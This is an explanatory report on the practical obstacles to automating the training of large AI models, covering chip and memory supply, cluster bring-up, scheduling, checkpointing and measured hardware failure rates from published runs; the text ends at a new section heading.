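# Practical limits on automating AI training: infrastructure, failed runs, data and human expertise

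## What has to happen for a large model to be trained?

Training a large AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well and can carry out useful tasks. Developers do this on thousands of AI chips (GPUs) that work together on one calculation for weeks. A training run is the whole process from launch to final weights, including any restarts. Much of the human labour goes into finding the chips, preparing the text, testing the recipe, watching for faults and judging the result. Ordinary software has long done parts of this work, and AI models now do a growing share of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point of that trend recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that nobody had reached that point. How far off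 it is depends partly on how much of the practical work can be done without people.

Few developers publish much about that practical work. One exception is Reflection, a company that makes open-weight models (anyone may download the weights). Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam's development from raw web pages to release tests, in enough detail to show the steps and their order.

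### From chips to launch

Someone first has to decide that the model is worth training. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, thinks many projects go wrong at this step and not in the code. The company's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the typical case, in which a team gets a hundred chips for three months, picks a model size more or less arbitrarily, and half a year later has a model that nobody uses.

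The next requirement is chips. Reflection pretrained Beam on a cluster, a set of connected machines, with 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Each machine, or node, holds four GPUs rather than the usual eight, and eighteen nodes share a rack. Links inside a rack carry 1.8 terabytes a second for each chip, more than ten times as much as the 400 gigabits a second between racks. Engineers therefore split the model so that the chips that exchanged the most data were in the same rack. The run used sixteen nodes per rack, and the other two did less important work until they were needed as spares.

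The training data has to be prepared before the training run starts. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Reflection began the web part of Beam's corpus with 245 billion raw pages. Extracting the text and removing exact copies left 97 billion documents, which Reflection then sorted by subject using classifiers and reduced further with filters. With code and scientific documents added, the corpus contained 13.7 trillion distinct tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model trained on them about 1.7 times on average, for a total of 23.8 trillion tokens.

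A full-size run costs too much to serve as an experiment, so developers try out the recipe on small models and extrapolate. Reflection built a "ladder" of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters that the model uses for any one token; Beam itself has 23.4 billion. Engineers fitted a curve to the ladder's results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the compute spent on training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, and it levels off at c. To judge a change, such as a new mixture of data, engineers train with the change and note the loss. They then read off the curve how much compute the old recipe would have needed to get there. Dividing that by the compute actually spent gives the compute efficiency:

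CE = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

A value of 1.10 means the old recipe would have needed 10% more compute to get the same result. Reflection treated differences under 5% as noise and accepted a change only if the gain held up across the ladder without making training less stable. It also had to shrink the data along with the models, because Beam would see the same documents more than once during training. A small model trained on the full corpus would never repeat a document, so the test would have hidden the effect of repetition.

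The method worked for Beam, whose loss at full size matched the curve's prediction, but it does not always work. Hugging Face has a strict rule against changing anything untested, yet its engineers still found that some promising results from small tests did not carry over to larger runs. While building SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, they restarted a run after a trillion tokens.

Reflection handled the launch like a software release. A "rev captain" for each area of work collected the changes, ran the checks and started the job. Engineers froze the code, ran the final configuration on a small part of the cluster, and compared its loss, speed and memory use with their estimates before starting the run on all the chips.

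### Why the chips must work in step

Pretraining repeats the same step several hundred thousand times. Software splits a batch of text among groups of chips, each group holding a copy of the model. Each group predicts its share of the text, measures the loss and computes a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. The groups combine their gradients, an update rule (the optimizer) adjusts the parameters, and every copy starts the next step with the same parameters. The settings in the *Beam Model Technical Report* imply a batch of about 50 million tokens and some 473,000 steps, at around three seconds each.

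The sum of the gradients is incomplete until the last one arrives, so each step takes as long as the slowest node. Delays are more frequent in larger clusters. If each node has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a brief delay in any given step, at least one node in a cluster of Beam's size (1,536 nodes) will be late in 1 − 0.999¹⁵³⁶, or about 78%, of the steps. A node that stops working (a fail-stop fault) halts the run, and a node that keeps working slowly (a fail-slow fault) delays all the others.

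Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied five months of records from a training cluster at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and traced delays from slow workers to several interacting causes besides hardware failure. Beam's engineers found one cause of delay in Python, the language that much training code uses, which pauses now and then to clear unused memory. When thousands of processes each pause at a different moment, the whole cluster keeps stopping to wait for one of them. Reflection turned off the automatic clearing and had every process clear its unused memory at the same time, once every 50 steps.

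### What a checkpoint holds

Because one failed node halts the whole run, training needs saved checkpoints to restart from. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and the rest of the training state. This includes the optimizer's running averages of past gradients for every parameter and more precise copies of the parameters, without which the run would not continue as before. The checkpoint also records how far the run has read into the data, so that it doesn't repeat or skip text.

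All this makes checkpoints large. One of Beam's pretraining checkpoints took up 7.7 terabytes, whereas the weights alone, in their usual 16-bit form, would take up about one terabyte. Reflection saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so at three seconds a step a failure could wipe out up to twelve or thirteen minutes of work, and restarting would take more time. Saving more often would reduce the loss but put more load on the network and storage. To keep the chips from idling during a save, software copies the state into each node's ordinary memory while the next step is under way, and a separate process writes it to disk. If the training job crashes in the meantime, that process can still finish writing the checkpoint.

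Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days and recovered from interruptions 103 times. Two people were on call at all times, in 24-hour shifts with a handover meeting between shifts. Alerts reached them when a failed job did not recover within the expected time, or when the loss or the gradients jumped, which can happen while every machine is running normally. They recorded each failure and its fix in a logbook that later shifts could search. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring large runs as tricky work that depends on rules of thumb and on-the-spot corrections.

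### The later stages and the decision to go on

A pretrained model can continue text, but it does not yet follow instructions reliably or work through a long task. Developers add those abilities in stages. In mid-training, the model continues training on a smaller, more selective corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it according to a score. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes these three stages in this order for two coding models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) adds a stage that lengthens the text the model can handle at once and another that trains it on preferences between answers. Instella-MoE's developers released a checkpoint from every major stage, so a checkpoint can also be a product or the starting point for someone else's training run.

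Instead of a corpus, RL needs RL environments, each consisting of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a check that scores the attempt. Beam's main RL stage used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, longer than its pretraining, and produced more than 100 million attempts. Four or five chips generated attempts for every chip that updated the weights, and the tasks ran in disposable virtual computers spread over more than 20 other clusters. Most of these machines do not have to stay synchronized, so when a node that generates attempts fails, the run loses some attempts and continues while software replaces the node. The failure of a node that updates the weights, however, restarts the entire training job from the previous checkpoint, as in pretraining.

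Developers evaluate the model throughout this process and again at the end. Reflection tested Beam on public benchmarks and on private tests, some drawn from licensed code that the model could not have seen in training. It also assessed the model for dangerous abilities and brought in outside firms to attack its safeguards. Someone then has to decide whether to train further, start again, release the model or stop. Test scores inform this decision but don't settle it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment after a security incident involving its agents, although the training itself had not failed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

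### Three things that "automation" can mean

People use the word for arrangements that have little in common, and a failed node shows the differences well.

Scripted automation is software that follows rules people wrote in advance. When one of Beam's nodes failed a health check, software marked it as unhealthy so that it would receive no new jobs. The scheduler found a healthy replacement, and the run resumed from its last checkpoint. A separate system then tried to repair the node by restarting it, cutting and restoring its power, or handing it over to the supplier. The node returned to service only after passing a stress test of two hours or more. None of this requires an AI model. Good scripts also reduce the expertise needed for a job. A colleague from outside the core team was able to run the first post-training stages of the smaller Laguna model because the company's shared tools recorded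 every earlier run and made it easy to copy.

The scripts can't handle a fault that matches none of their rules, such as when replacement nodes keep crashing too. An engineer may then hand the problem to an agent, an AI model that works over many steps by running commands and reading the results. In a case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person. It was a delegated task, because the agent chose the method but a person had noticed the problem, decided it was worth solving and picked the agent to solve it.

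An end-to-end automated system would plan, prepare and evaluate the whole training run without people handing it tasks along the way. Dealing with a failed node would be a small part of that work. The system would have to decide whether to continue with fewer nodes, press the supplier for better ones, move the run elsewhere or abandon it, and it would need the authority to act on its decision.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A cluster that restarts itself after nearly every fault shows that its engineers wrote good scripts. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided, but people had chosen and set those tasks. There are also many degrees of automation between these cases. Chan and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" for anything from a model that suggests hypotheses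 to teams of artificial researchers that do the whole job.

### Six phases of AI research work

To say which parts of the work have changed hands, one needs a list of the parts. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI drew one up in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O\*NET, a database that breaks about a thousand American jobs into tasks, and does the same for a frontier AI company with more than sixty tasks in six phases:

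- **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where resources go.
- **Design** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build** code and datasets.
- **Run** training and evaluations, the hardware, and the service to users.
- **Analyze** experiments, models and outside work.
- **Communicate** findings, status and decisions.

The three considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but dropped the idea because jobs such as writing experiment code would have appeared in every stage. They also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. The scale measures only AI's contribution, so a task that an ordinary script handles well would score 0 even though no person does it. They describe the ratings as subjective and the list as a first attempt.

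In September 2026 OpenAI used the six phases to classify the text that its coding agents had produced since January. Every category had grown. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and the monitoring of runs rose notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. The amount of text may be a poor measure of planning, since a decision to stop a run may take one sentence and the code for the run may take many thousands of lines.

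The steps of a run don't match these phases one to one. Watching and repairing happen almost entirely in Run, while testing the recipe moves back and forth between Design, Build, Run and Analyze. Buying chips has no phase of its own, though the decision to spend money on them is part of Decide. In the table, "hands" means physical work on machines, "judgement" means a choice that no fixed rule settles, and "authority" means the right to commit money or accept a risk.

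| Step | Main phases | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose to train a model | Decide | Judgement about its purpose; authority to spend |
| Obtain and connect chips | Decide, Run | Authority to sign for them; hands to install them; software to test each node |
| Prepare data | Build | Software to extract, filter and pack text; judgement about what is worth keeping |
| Test the recipe at small scale | Design, Analyze | Software to train and compare models; judgement about which changes to try |
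| Launch pretraining | Run | Software to start the job; authority to commit the cluster |
| Watch and repair | Run, Communicate | Software to detect faults and restart; hands to replace parts; judgement about odd signals |
| Run the later stages, including RL | Build, Run | Software for tasks and scoring; judgement about what to reward |
| Evaluate | Analyze | Software to run tests; judgement about what the scores mean |
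| Continue, stop or release | Decide, Communicate | Judgement about the evidence; authority to accept the risk |

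## What does it take to get a working cluster?

To train a model, a developer needs chips, electricity, people to install and connect the machines, and software to allocate them among jobs. New hardware then needs a period of adjustment, which engineers call bring-up, before it runs at full speed. Delays can come from limited factory output, missing approvals, too few workers, or faults that nobody has seen before, so AI agents could take over some of this work more easily than the rest.

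### Chips, memory and power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as Nvidia's H100 chip came into wide use. Epoch AI found hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

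Demand for computing still exceeds supply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A developer without its own data centers has to rent machines, and it often competes for them with the companies that own them.

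Memory is also scarce. Each Nvidia B200 chip carries 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's advanced memory, and they have been selling it years ahead. In June 2026 Micron expected supply to stay tight beyond 2027 and had long-term deals worth $100 billion (Li, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*, 2026). By August, memory makers had agreed with customers on who would get much of their 2027 capacity, according to Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026). At the end of November, Faisal's *AI Ate the Memory Market* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that SK Hynix had sold out through 2029 and that Micron had sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance. Some buyers were signing five-year contracts and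 paying billions of dollars up front.

The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expected the worst of the memory shortage to last until mid-2027 and saw little chance of supply meeting demand before late 2028 (Herbst, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, 2026). Companies that sell memory gain from talk of scarcity, so their forecasts should be treated with some caution. The contracts are better evidence, because the buyers have committed their own money based on the same expectation.

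The chips then need a building with enough electricity. In November 2026 the largest AI data center by power was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs a site for Anthropic with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. The data center figures exclude cooling, for which Epoch AI usually adds about a fifth for a company like Amazon. That would bring New Carlisle's peak demand to roughly 1,240 megawatts.

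These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI infers some of them from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It expects about 80% of the estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking of the top three could easily be wrong. Colossus 2 is the largest by computing capacity rather than power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

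Many more are planned. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The developers of the largest ones intend to generate their own power off the grid, so they won't have to wait for a grid connection, but they will have to build a power plant as well. At Meta's Hyperion site, 72-ton robots are already helping to build the solar power supply, as Ticong reported in *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (2026).

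Money seems to be less of an obstacle for the leading developers, at least for now. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, but Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the constraint on the company's computing capacity in the near future.

The main constraints on supply are lead times and contracts. Beam's pretraining took 22 days, while a large site can take nearly two years to build and some memory contracts last five years. An agent could compare offers, draft agreements and track deliveries, but this would save little time while the factories are sold out. The seller would still want a customer that can pay a deposit and be taken to court.

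### Installing and repairing the machines

Even a fairly small cluster needs a lot of cabling. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 63-node cluster in South Korea where Upstage trained the Solar Open model. Lablup makes the software that managed the cluster. Each node had eight ports for the network that carried gradients between nodes, which makes 504 connections, not counting links between switches or the separate storage and management networks. Someone has to plug in each cable and replace it when it fails.

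Software can do much of the testing, but the repair scripts on Beam's cluster could not remove a broken part, so the supplier's technicians had to do it. An agent could also direct repairs by sending technicians work orders, but people would still have to carry them out.

Meta is testing robots for some of this work, including swapping cables and restarting servers, as Abdullahi reported in *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). The robots come from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB, according to the technology site tbreak, which relayed the original WIRED story. The trials also include reseating hardware, which means taking a part out and pushing it back in to restore a bad contact.

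Meta already uses robots for simpler jobs. A self-driving tug moves heavy server racks, and a wheeled robot tracks inventory at several sites. Meta is also testing the inventory robot for spotting failed machines, but its camera cannot tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still do some of the checks. The robots in the newer trials need human supervision for delicate work. They also have trouble with speed, battery life and the crowded surroundings of a data center, according to the trade site Techstrong.it.

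Some of these limits look temporary. A better camera would solve the problem with the lights, and software can often read a server's status over the network anyway. Plugging in a cable behind a bundle of other cables is harder. Researchers at Microsoft used two robot arms, one to move the cables aside and the other to insert a transceiver (the part that converts electrical signals to light and back) into the port. The arms completed the whole task in laboratory experiments with varied cable arrangements, but doing it unattended in a rack full of running machines is a much stricter test.

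The obstacle to automating this work is therefore the physical handling it requires, and that obstacle may well shrink. Data centers suit robots better than most workplaces do, because they contain thousands of nearly identical machines and the operator can redesign racks and connectors so that robots can reach them more easily.

### Reserving every node at once

Once the machines work, a program called a scheduler assigns nodes to jobs. For most computing jobs, it can hand out nodes as they become free. But a training run needs all of its nodes at once, because the chips set up their communication channels together at the start, and the setup hangs if some are missing.

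Handing out nodes one at a time could therefore block the whole cluster. Suppose two jobs each need 40 nodes of a 63-node cluster, and the scheduler gives 32 to one and 31 to the other. Neither job can start, and neither releases its nodes, so all 63 are idle. Gang scheduling prevents this by treating each job's request as a single unit. Lablup's scheduler, Sokovan, reserves all the nodes a job needs in one step if enough are free. Otherwise, the job stays in the queue and holds no nodes.

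Sokovan also decides where a job goes inside each node, without needing an AI model or a person. It tries to give the job a GPU, processor cores and memory that sit close together, since fetching data from farther away in the machine takes longer. In earlier research that Lablup cites, this kind of placement raised throughput by up to 30%.

People still influenced the result on the Korean cluster. Solar Open's training used 60 of the 63 nodes, leaving three spares. When operators suspected a node was slow, they started a small job on it so the scheduler would count it as busy and leave it out of the main run. *From Detection to Recovery* covers 224 multi-node sessions over 73 days, in which three nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Most of these were deliberate. One of the three nodes was running a small job of this kind whenever it was outside the main run.

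The scheduler could count free nodes but had no measure of how reliable each one was. The system did not record the speed of each training step, so operators found slow nodes by noticing that some sessions ran more slowly than others. Better measurement could largely close this gap in knowledge.

Contracts can also keep hardware out of use. After a hardware replacement on the same cluster, nobody renewed the licences for the GPUs, so the affected nodes could not rejoin the pool. With fewer than 60 nodes available, the software's automatic retries failed for hours. The operators later switched to floating licences, which are not tied to a particular machine. An agent could easily have found the expired licences, but it would have needed permission to renew them.

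### Bring-up on new chips

Solar Open is a good case for studying bring-up because Upstage trained it on B200 chips shortly after their release. The model has 102 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. The size of the cluster, which was part of a South Korean government programme for home-grown AI, largely determined the size of the model. According to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the team had 480 GPUs, wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months, and calculated that a model with about 100 billion parameters would fit those limits.

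The software was not ready for the chips. Triton, a compiler that turns code into GPU programs, did not yet support version 13.0 of CUDA, the Nvidia software that runs them. Another component, which computes how tokens relate to one another, stopped the rest of the model's code from compiling. Engineers patched Triton by hand and changed the second component. Later releases of PyTorch, the underlying framework, fixed both problems and added support for a faster 8-bit number format. Together these updates made training 11.3% faster.

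Other faults produced no error message. One part of the model correctly converted its numbers to a more precise 32-bit format but did not convert them back, so later calculations also ran in the slower format. Fixing this raised speed by 13.7% and did not affect how well the model learned. The training software also padded and rearranged data for a way of splitting up the model that Upstage was not using. Skipping those steps added another 14.5%.

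Training also became less efficient as the cluster grew. The software processed 5,500 tokens a second on 16 nodes but only 4,267 on 60. These figures must be per GPU, because at that total rate the run would have taken more than a century. The 22% drop is equivalent to losing about 13 of the 60 nodes. It happened because combining gradients across the network took longer as more nodes joined.

Engineers responded by dividing the cluster into six groups of ten nodes and gave each group a complete copy of the model. Most communication then stayed within a group, and the groups only had to combine their gradients. Speed rose to 5,400 tokens a second, almost as fast as on 16 nodes.

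Together, the changes made during bring-up raised the speed from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens per second per GPU. At the original speed, pretraining on 19.7 trillion tokens would have taken 480 GPUs about 119 days, well over the three-month limit. The faster speed cut this to about 66 days, not counting interruptions.

The engineers here lacked knowledge, much of which soon became widely available. A team that starts on B200 chips today gets several of these fixes by installing current software. But each new generation of chips brings its own gaps in knowledge, and Nvidia has now begun to ship the next one, Rubin.

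Agents are probably well suited to some of this work. A compiler error or a wrong number format should show up on a single node, where an agent can read the code, change one thing and measure the speed again within minutes. Claude used much the same method to diagnose the crashing training jobs at Anthropic in two hours. The slowdown between 16 and 60 nodes is harder to diagnose, because an engineer or an agent needs the larger cluster to see it.

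### A fault that appeared only at sixty nodes

The clearest example of a fault that small tests miss came from Solar Open's storage. Loading the data before training caused no trouble in tests on two to four nodes, but on all 60 nodes it took more than eight hours when it should have taken minutes.

Five organizations ran the cluster. SK Telecom operated the cloud service, Upstage built the model, Lablup provided the management software, Nvidia the hardware and VAST Data the storage. At first, none of them could explain the delay using data from its own part of the system. The training software's logs showed only that the run was slow to start, and the storage system's measurements did not show which pattern of requests caused it. Each node was receiving about 4 to 10 gigabytes a second, which looked normal for a single machine.

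The five organizations had agreed to send their measurements to a shared monitoring system, so their engineers could line up the records of the training software, scheduler, network and storage on one timeline. The comparison showed that the storage was receiving many small reads from scattered places, although the training software was supposed to read large files from beginning to end. A storage system has to look up where each piece of data is before delivering it, and the service that handled these look-ups was overloaded.

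The small tests missed this because every worker process opened the complete dataset before picking out its own share. With one worker for each GPU, a test on two to four nodes has 16 to 32 workers going through all the files, while the full cluster has 480. The storage could handle the smaller number but not 480.

Upstage changed the software so that each worker opened only the files containing its share, and startup time fell to about eight minutes. The *Solar Open Technical Report* attributes the improvement to this change, while *From Detection to Recovery* also credits adjustments to the storage system, such as deleting old files in the background. Neither report separates the two effects.

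Lablup concludes that no single team could have found the cause alone and that tests on a few nodes cannot reveal such faults. One incident is weak evidence for such a general claim, and Lablup sells the kind of software that made the shared diagnosis possible. Upstage's engineers might have found the same change by trial and error. A company that owned the whole system, from the chips to the storage, would have had all the measurements in one place from the start. Still, the drop in speed between 16 and 60 nodes was a second problem in the same run that grew with cluster size, and it was caused by the network, not the storage.

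For an agent, the first difficulty is how much cluster time each attempt takes. A single eight-hour start on 480 GPUs uses 3,840 GPU-hours. If an agent tried ten settings one after another and each took that long, it would occupy the entire cluster for more than three days. There was little idle time for such experiments, because 60-node sessions took up about 97% of the period that Lablup analysed. Once engineers know the cause, they can probably imitate it on a few nodes by starting hundreds of loading processes, but until then they have no reason to think of this test.

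The second difficulty is access to data. An agent working for Upstage alone would have seen the same uninformative logs as Upstage's staff. With the shared records, it might well have been faster than the engineers, since software is good at comparing hundreds of measurements over time. But those records were available only because five organizations had agreed to pool them. Lablup has published only totals and charts from the cluster because contracts and confidentiality rules prevent it from releasing the underlying data. Outside developers therefore cannot use those records to train or test agents on faults of this kind.

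## How often do large training runs break?

Even after a cluster is working, something in it soon fails. The best-known public record comes from Llama 3 405B, a model that Meta pretrained on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for firmware upgrades and changes to the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

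Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. More than 90% of the elapsed time still went into useful training. Meta does not define "significant" and presumably did not count the later work of technicians who replaced broken parts. Even so, a run can fail several times a day without needing many people.

### What breaks

Meta put about 78% of the unexpected interruptions down to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory another 72. Software bugs came next with 54, then network switches and cables with 35 and unplanned maintenance with 32. (The paper gives faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.)

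Software caused a larger share of faults at ByteDance. In *Minder*, Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024) classified seven months of faults from 2023 in the company's training jobs, some of which ran on 10,000 GPUs or more. Hardware inside a machine accounted for 55.8% of the faults, software inside a machine for 28.0%, the network between machines for 6.0%, and other causes for 10.3%. Memory errors alone made up 38.9%.

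*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, reports about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 jobs over three months. Only 0.3% were GPU memory errors, while 36.1% were CUDA errors, which Nvidia's GPU software reports when something goes wrong on a chip. Much of the difference from the earlier count probably comes from labelling, because the later paper classifies incidents by symptom, and a broken memory chip can show up as a CUDA error.

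The same symptom can also have different causes. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance's engineers examined 62 cases in which a program had tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access, and traced 41 to the training code and 21 to the infrastructure. Of 26 jobs that hung (stopped making progress without an error message), 21 had infrastructure problems and 5 had problems in the code. The percentages in lists of failures by symptom are therefore a poor guide to what an engineer or an agent would have to fix.

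People also restart training deliberately to change the code or the data, which accounted for 17.3% of the incidents Wan and colleagues counted. One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days. At Llama 3's rate, unexpected faults would have stopped a job of that size only about five times, so many of the other restarts were probably due to people changing the code.

The ranking of causes at Meta has changed since Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions of a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU processors, once the leading cause, had fallen to 7.4% of interruptions after engineers dealt with specific faults and removed faulty GPUs more aggressively. GPU memory was now the leading cause, at 22.9%. Devices on PCIe, the connection between components inside a server, had risen from a negligible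 share to 18.0%, partly because a firmware bug was switching storage drives into read-only mode. Hardware as a whole still caused 78% of interruptions.

### Failures per GPU-hour

Llama 3's 419 interruptions in 54 days work out at one every 3.1 hours. With 16,384 GPUs running, that is about 51,000 GPU-hours for each interruption, so a single GPU would run for nearly six years before it stopped anything. Large runs break often because they have so many parts that can fail. If each GPU brings a run down at a rate λ, independently of the others, a run on N GPUs will stop on average every

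T = 1/(Nλ)

hours. At Llama 3's rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. The chance of training for t hours without a stop is e^(−t/T), which for a whole day at Llama 3's size is about 1 in 2,300. Network links give a similar result by themselves. *MCCL* (2026) relays an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU job would still lose its first one in under half an hour.

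*From Detection to Recovery* reports 17 failures in 55 days on the Korean cluster that trained Solar Open. Five were faults in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same node. Two were memory errors, two were GPUs that dropped out, two were unreachable nodes, and one was a GPU that stopped executing its program. The other five fell into a mixed category that includes slowdowns. The cluster had 504 GPUs, so it averaged one failure every 3.2 days, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours or so. The developers of another model, K2, had hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025), which is roughly consistent with that rate.

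The difference between 39,000 and 51,000 GPU-hours per failure doesn't show that the newer B200 chips fail more often than H100s, because the B200 figure is based on only 17 failures. With so few, the true figure could be anywhere from about 24,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours. Meta and Lablup also counted different things. Meta counted every unexpected stop of one run, including software bugs. Lablup relied largely on error codes from the GPU driver, which miss some network and software faults, and it included problems that slowed a node without stopping it.

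Lablup's own totals for the same 55 days vary almost as much. It counts 21 failures in 14 stoppages when it looks at individual nodes, and 23 abnormal endings when it looks at training sessions. The 23 abnormal endings work out to one every 56 hours of training, or about 27,000 GPU-hours on the 480 GPUs in use. The 14 stoppages, measured across the whole cluster, would work out to one every 48,000 GPU-hours or so.

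Meta's research clusters provide a much larger sample. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of data from two clusters with 24,000 A100 chips in total, which ran 4 million jobs and used more than 150 million GPU-hours. On the larger cluster, hardware failures hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the computing time, because large jobs are rare and far more likely to be hit by one. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days and the smaller one had 2.34.

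Using the higher rate, the researchers projected that a 16,384-GPU job would fail every 1.8 hours and a 131,072-GPU job every 14 minutes. They found that the formula fitted larger jobs well, but they report 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs, far below the 29 hours the formula gives. Llama 3's training run, which used 16,384 GPUs, failed less often than they projected.

The table converts these records to the same unit, assuming eight GPUs in each of Meta's servers. The last column relies on the assumption that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. Beam's figures come from the 103 recoveries during its pretraining on rack-scale machines.

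| Record | What it counts | GPU-hours for each | Interval at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruptions of one run | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger A100 cluster | Failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller A100 cluster | Failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 82,000 | 49 minutes |
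| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions of a recurring job | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, 504 B200s | Failures across the cluster | 39,000 | 23 minutes |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 6,144 GB300s | Recoveries during pretraining | 31,000 | 19 minutes |

The failure rates in these records differ by less than a factor of three. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites a much higher second-hand figure of 100 to 230 critical failures a week on a cluster of around 10,000 GPUs, or one for every 7,000 to 17,000 GPU-hours. That figure covers the whole cluster, so the failures may not all have affected the same run.

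### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formula assumes that faults are independent and occur at a constant rate, and neither is quite true. On Meta's larger research cluster, the monthly average ranged from 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023. In spring 2024, engineers added a check for missing storage connections and began to see failures that had probably been happening all along. That summer, bad network links on a handful of nodes pushed the rate up again.

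Failures also cluster on particular machines. In the Korean cluster, error codes identified the node and time for ten failures, and two nodes accounted for five of them. One of those nodes failed twice on the same day. Finding and removing such machines can lower the failure rate for the whole run, which is part of how Meta reduced its GPU faults. Llama 3's training run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 2.3 in Meta's later job on twice as many GPUs.

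Interruptions per GPU may rise as clusters grow. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a 100,000-GPU job should stop about every 50 minutes. Yet Salpekar and colleagues give 18 minutes for a job of that size and do not explain the difference. A cluster that large spans several buildings and needs more layers of network equipment, so it may have more parts per GPU that can fail. The rate on Meta's larger research cluster would also give 18 minutes, though this may be a coincidence. If the shorter interval is right, estimates from smaller runs overstate the time between interruptions by nearly a factor of three.

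New chips could change the rate as well. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as older A100s. The H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, which would explain only part of the increase. The table shows no clear trend in total failures for newer chips. The only rack-scale record in it, Beam's, counts recoveries rather than broken parts.

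### Nodes that slow down without stopping

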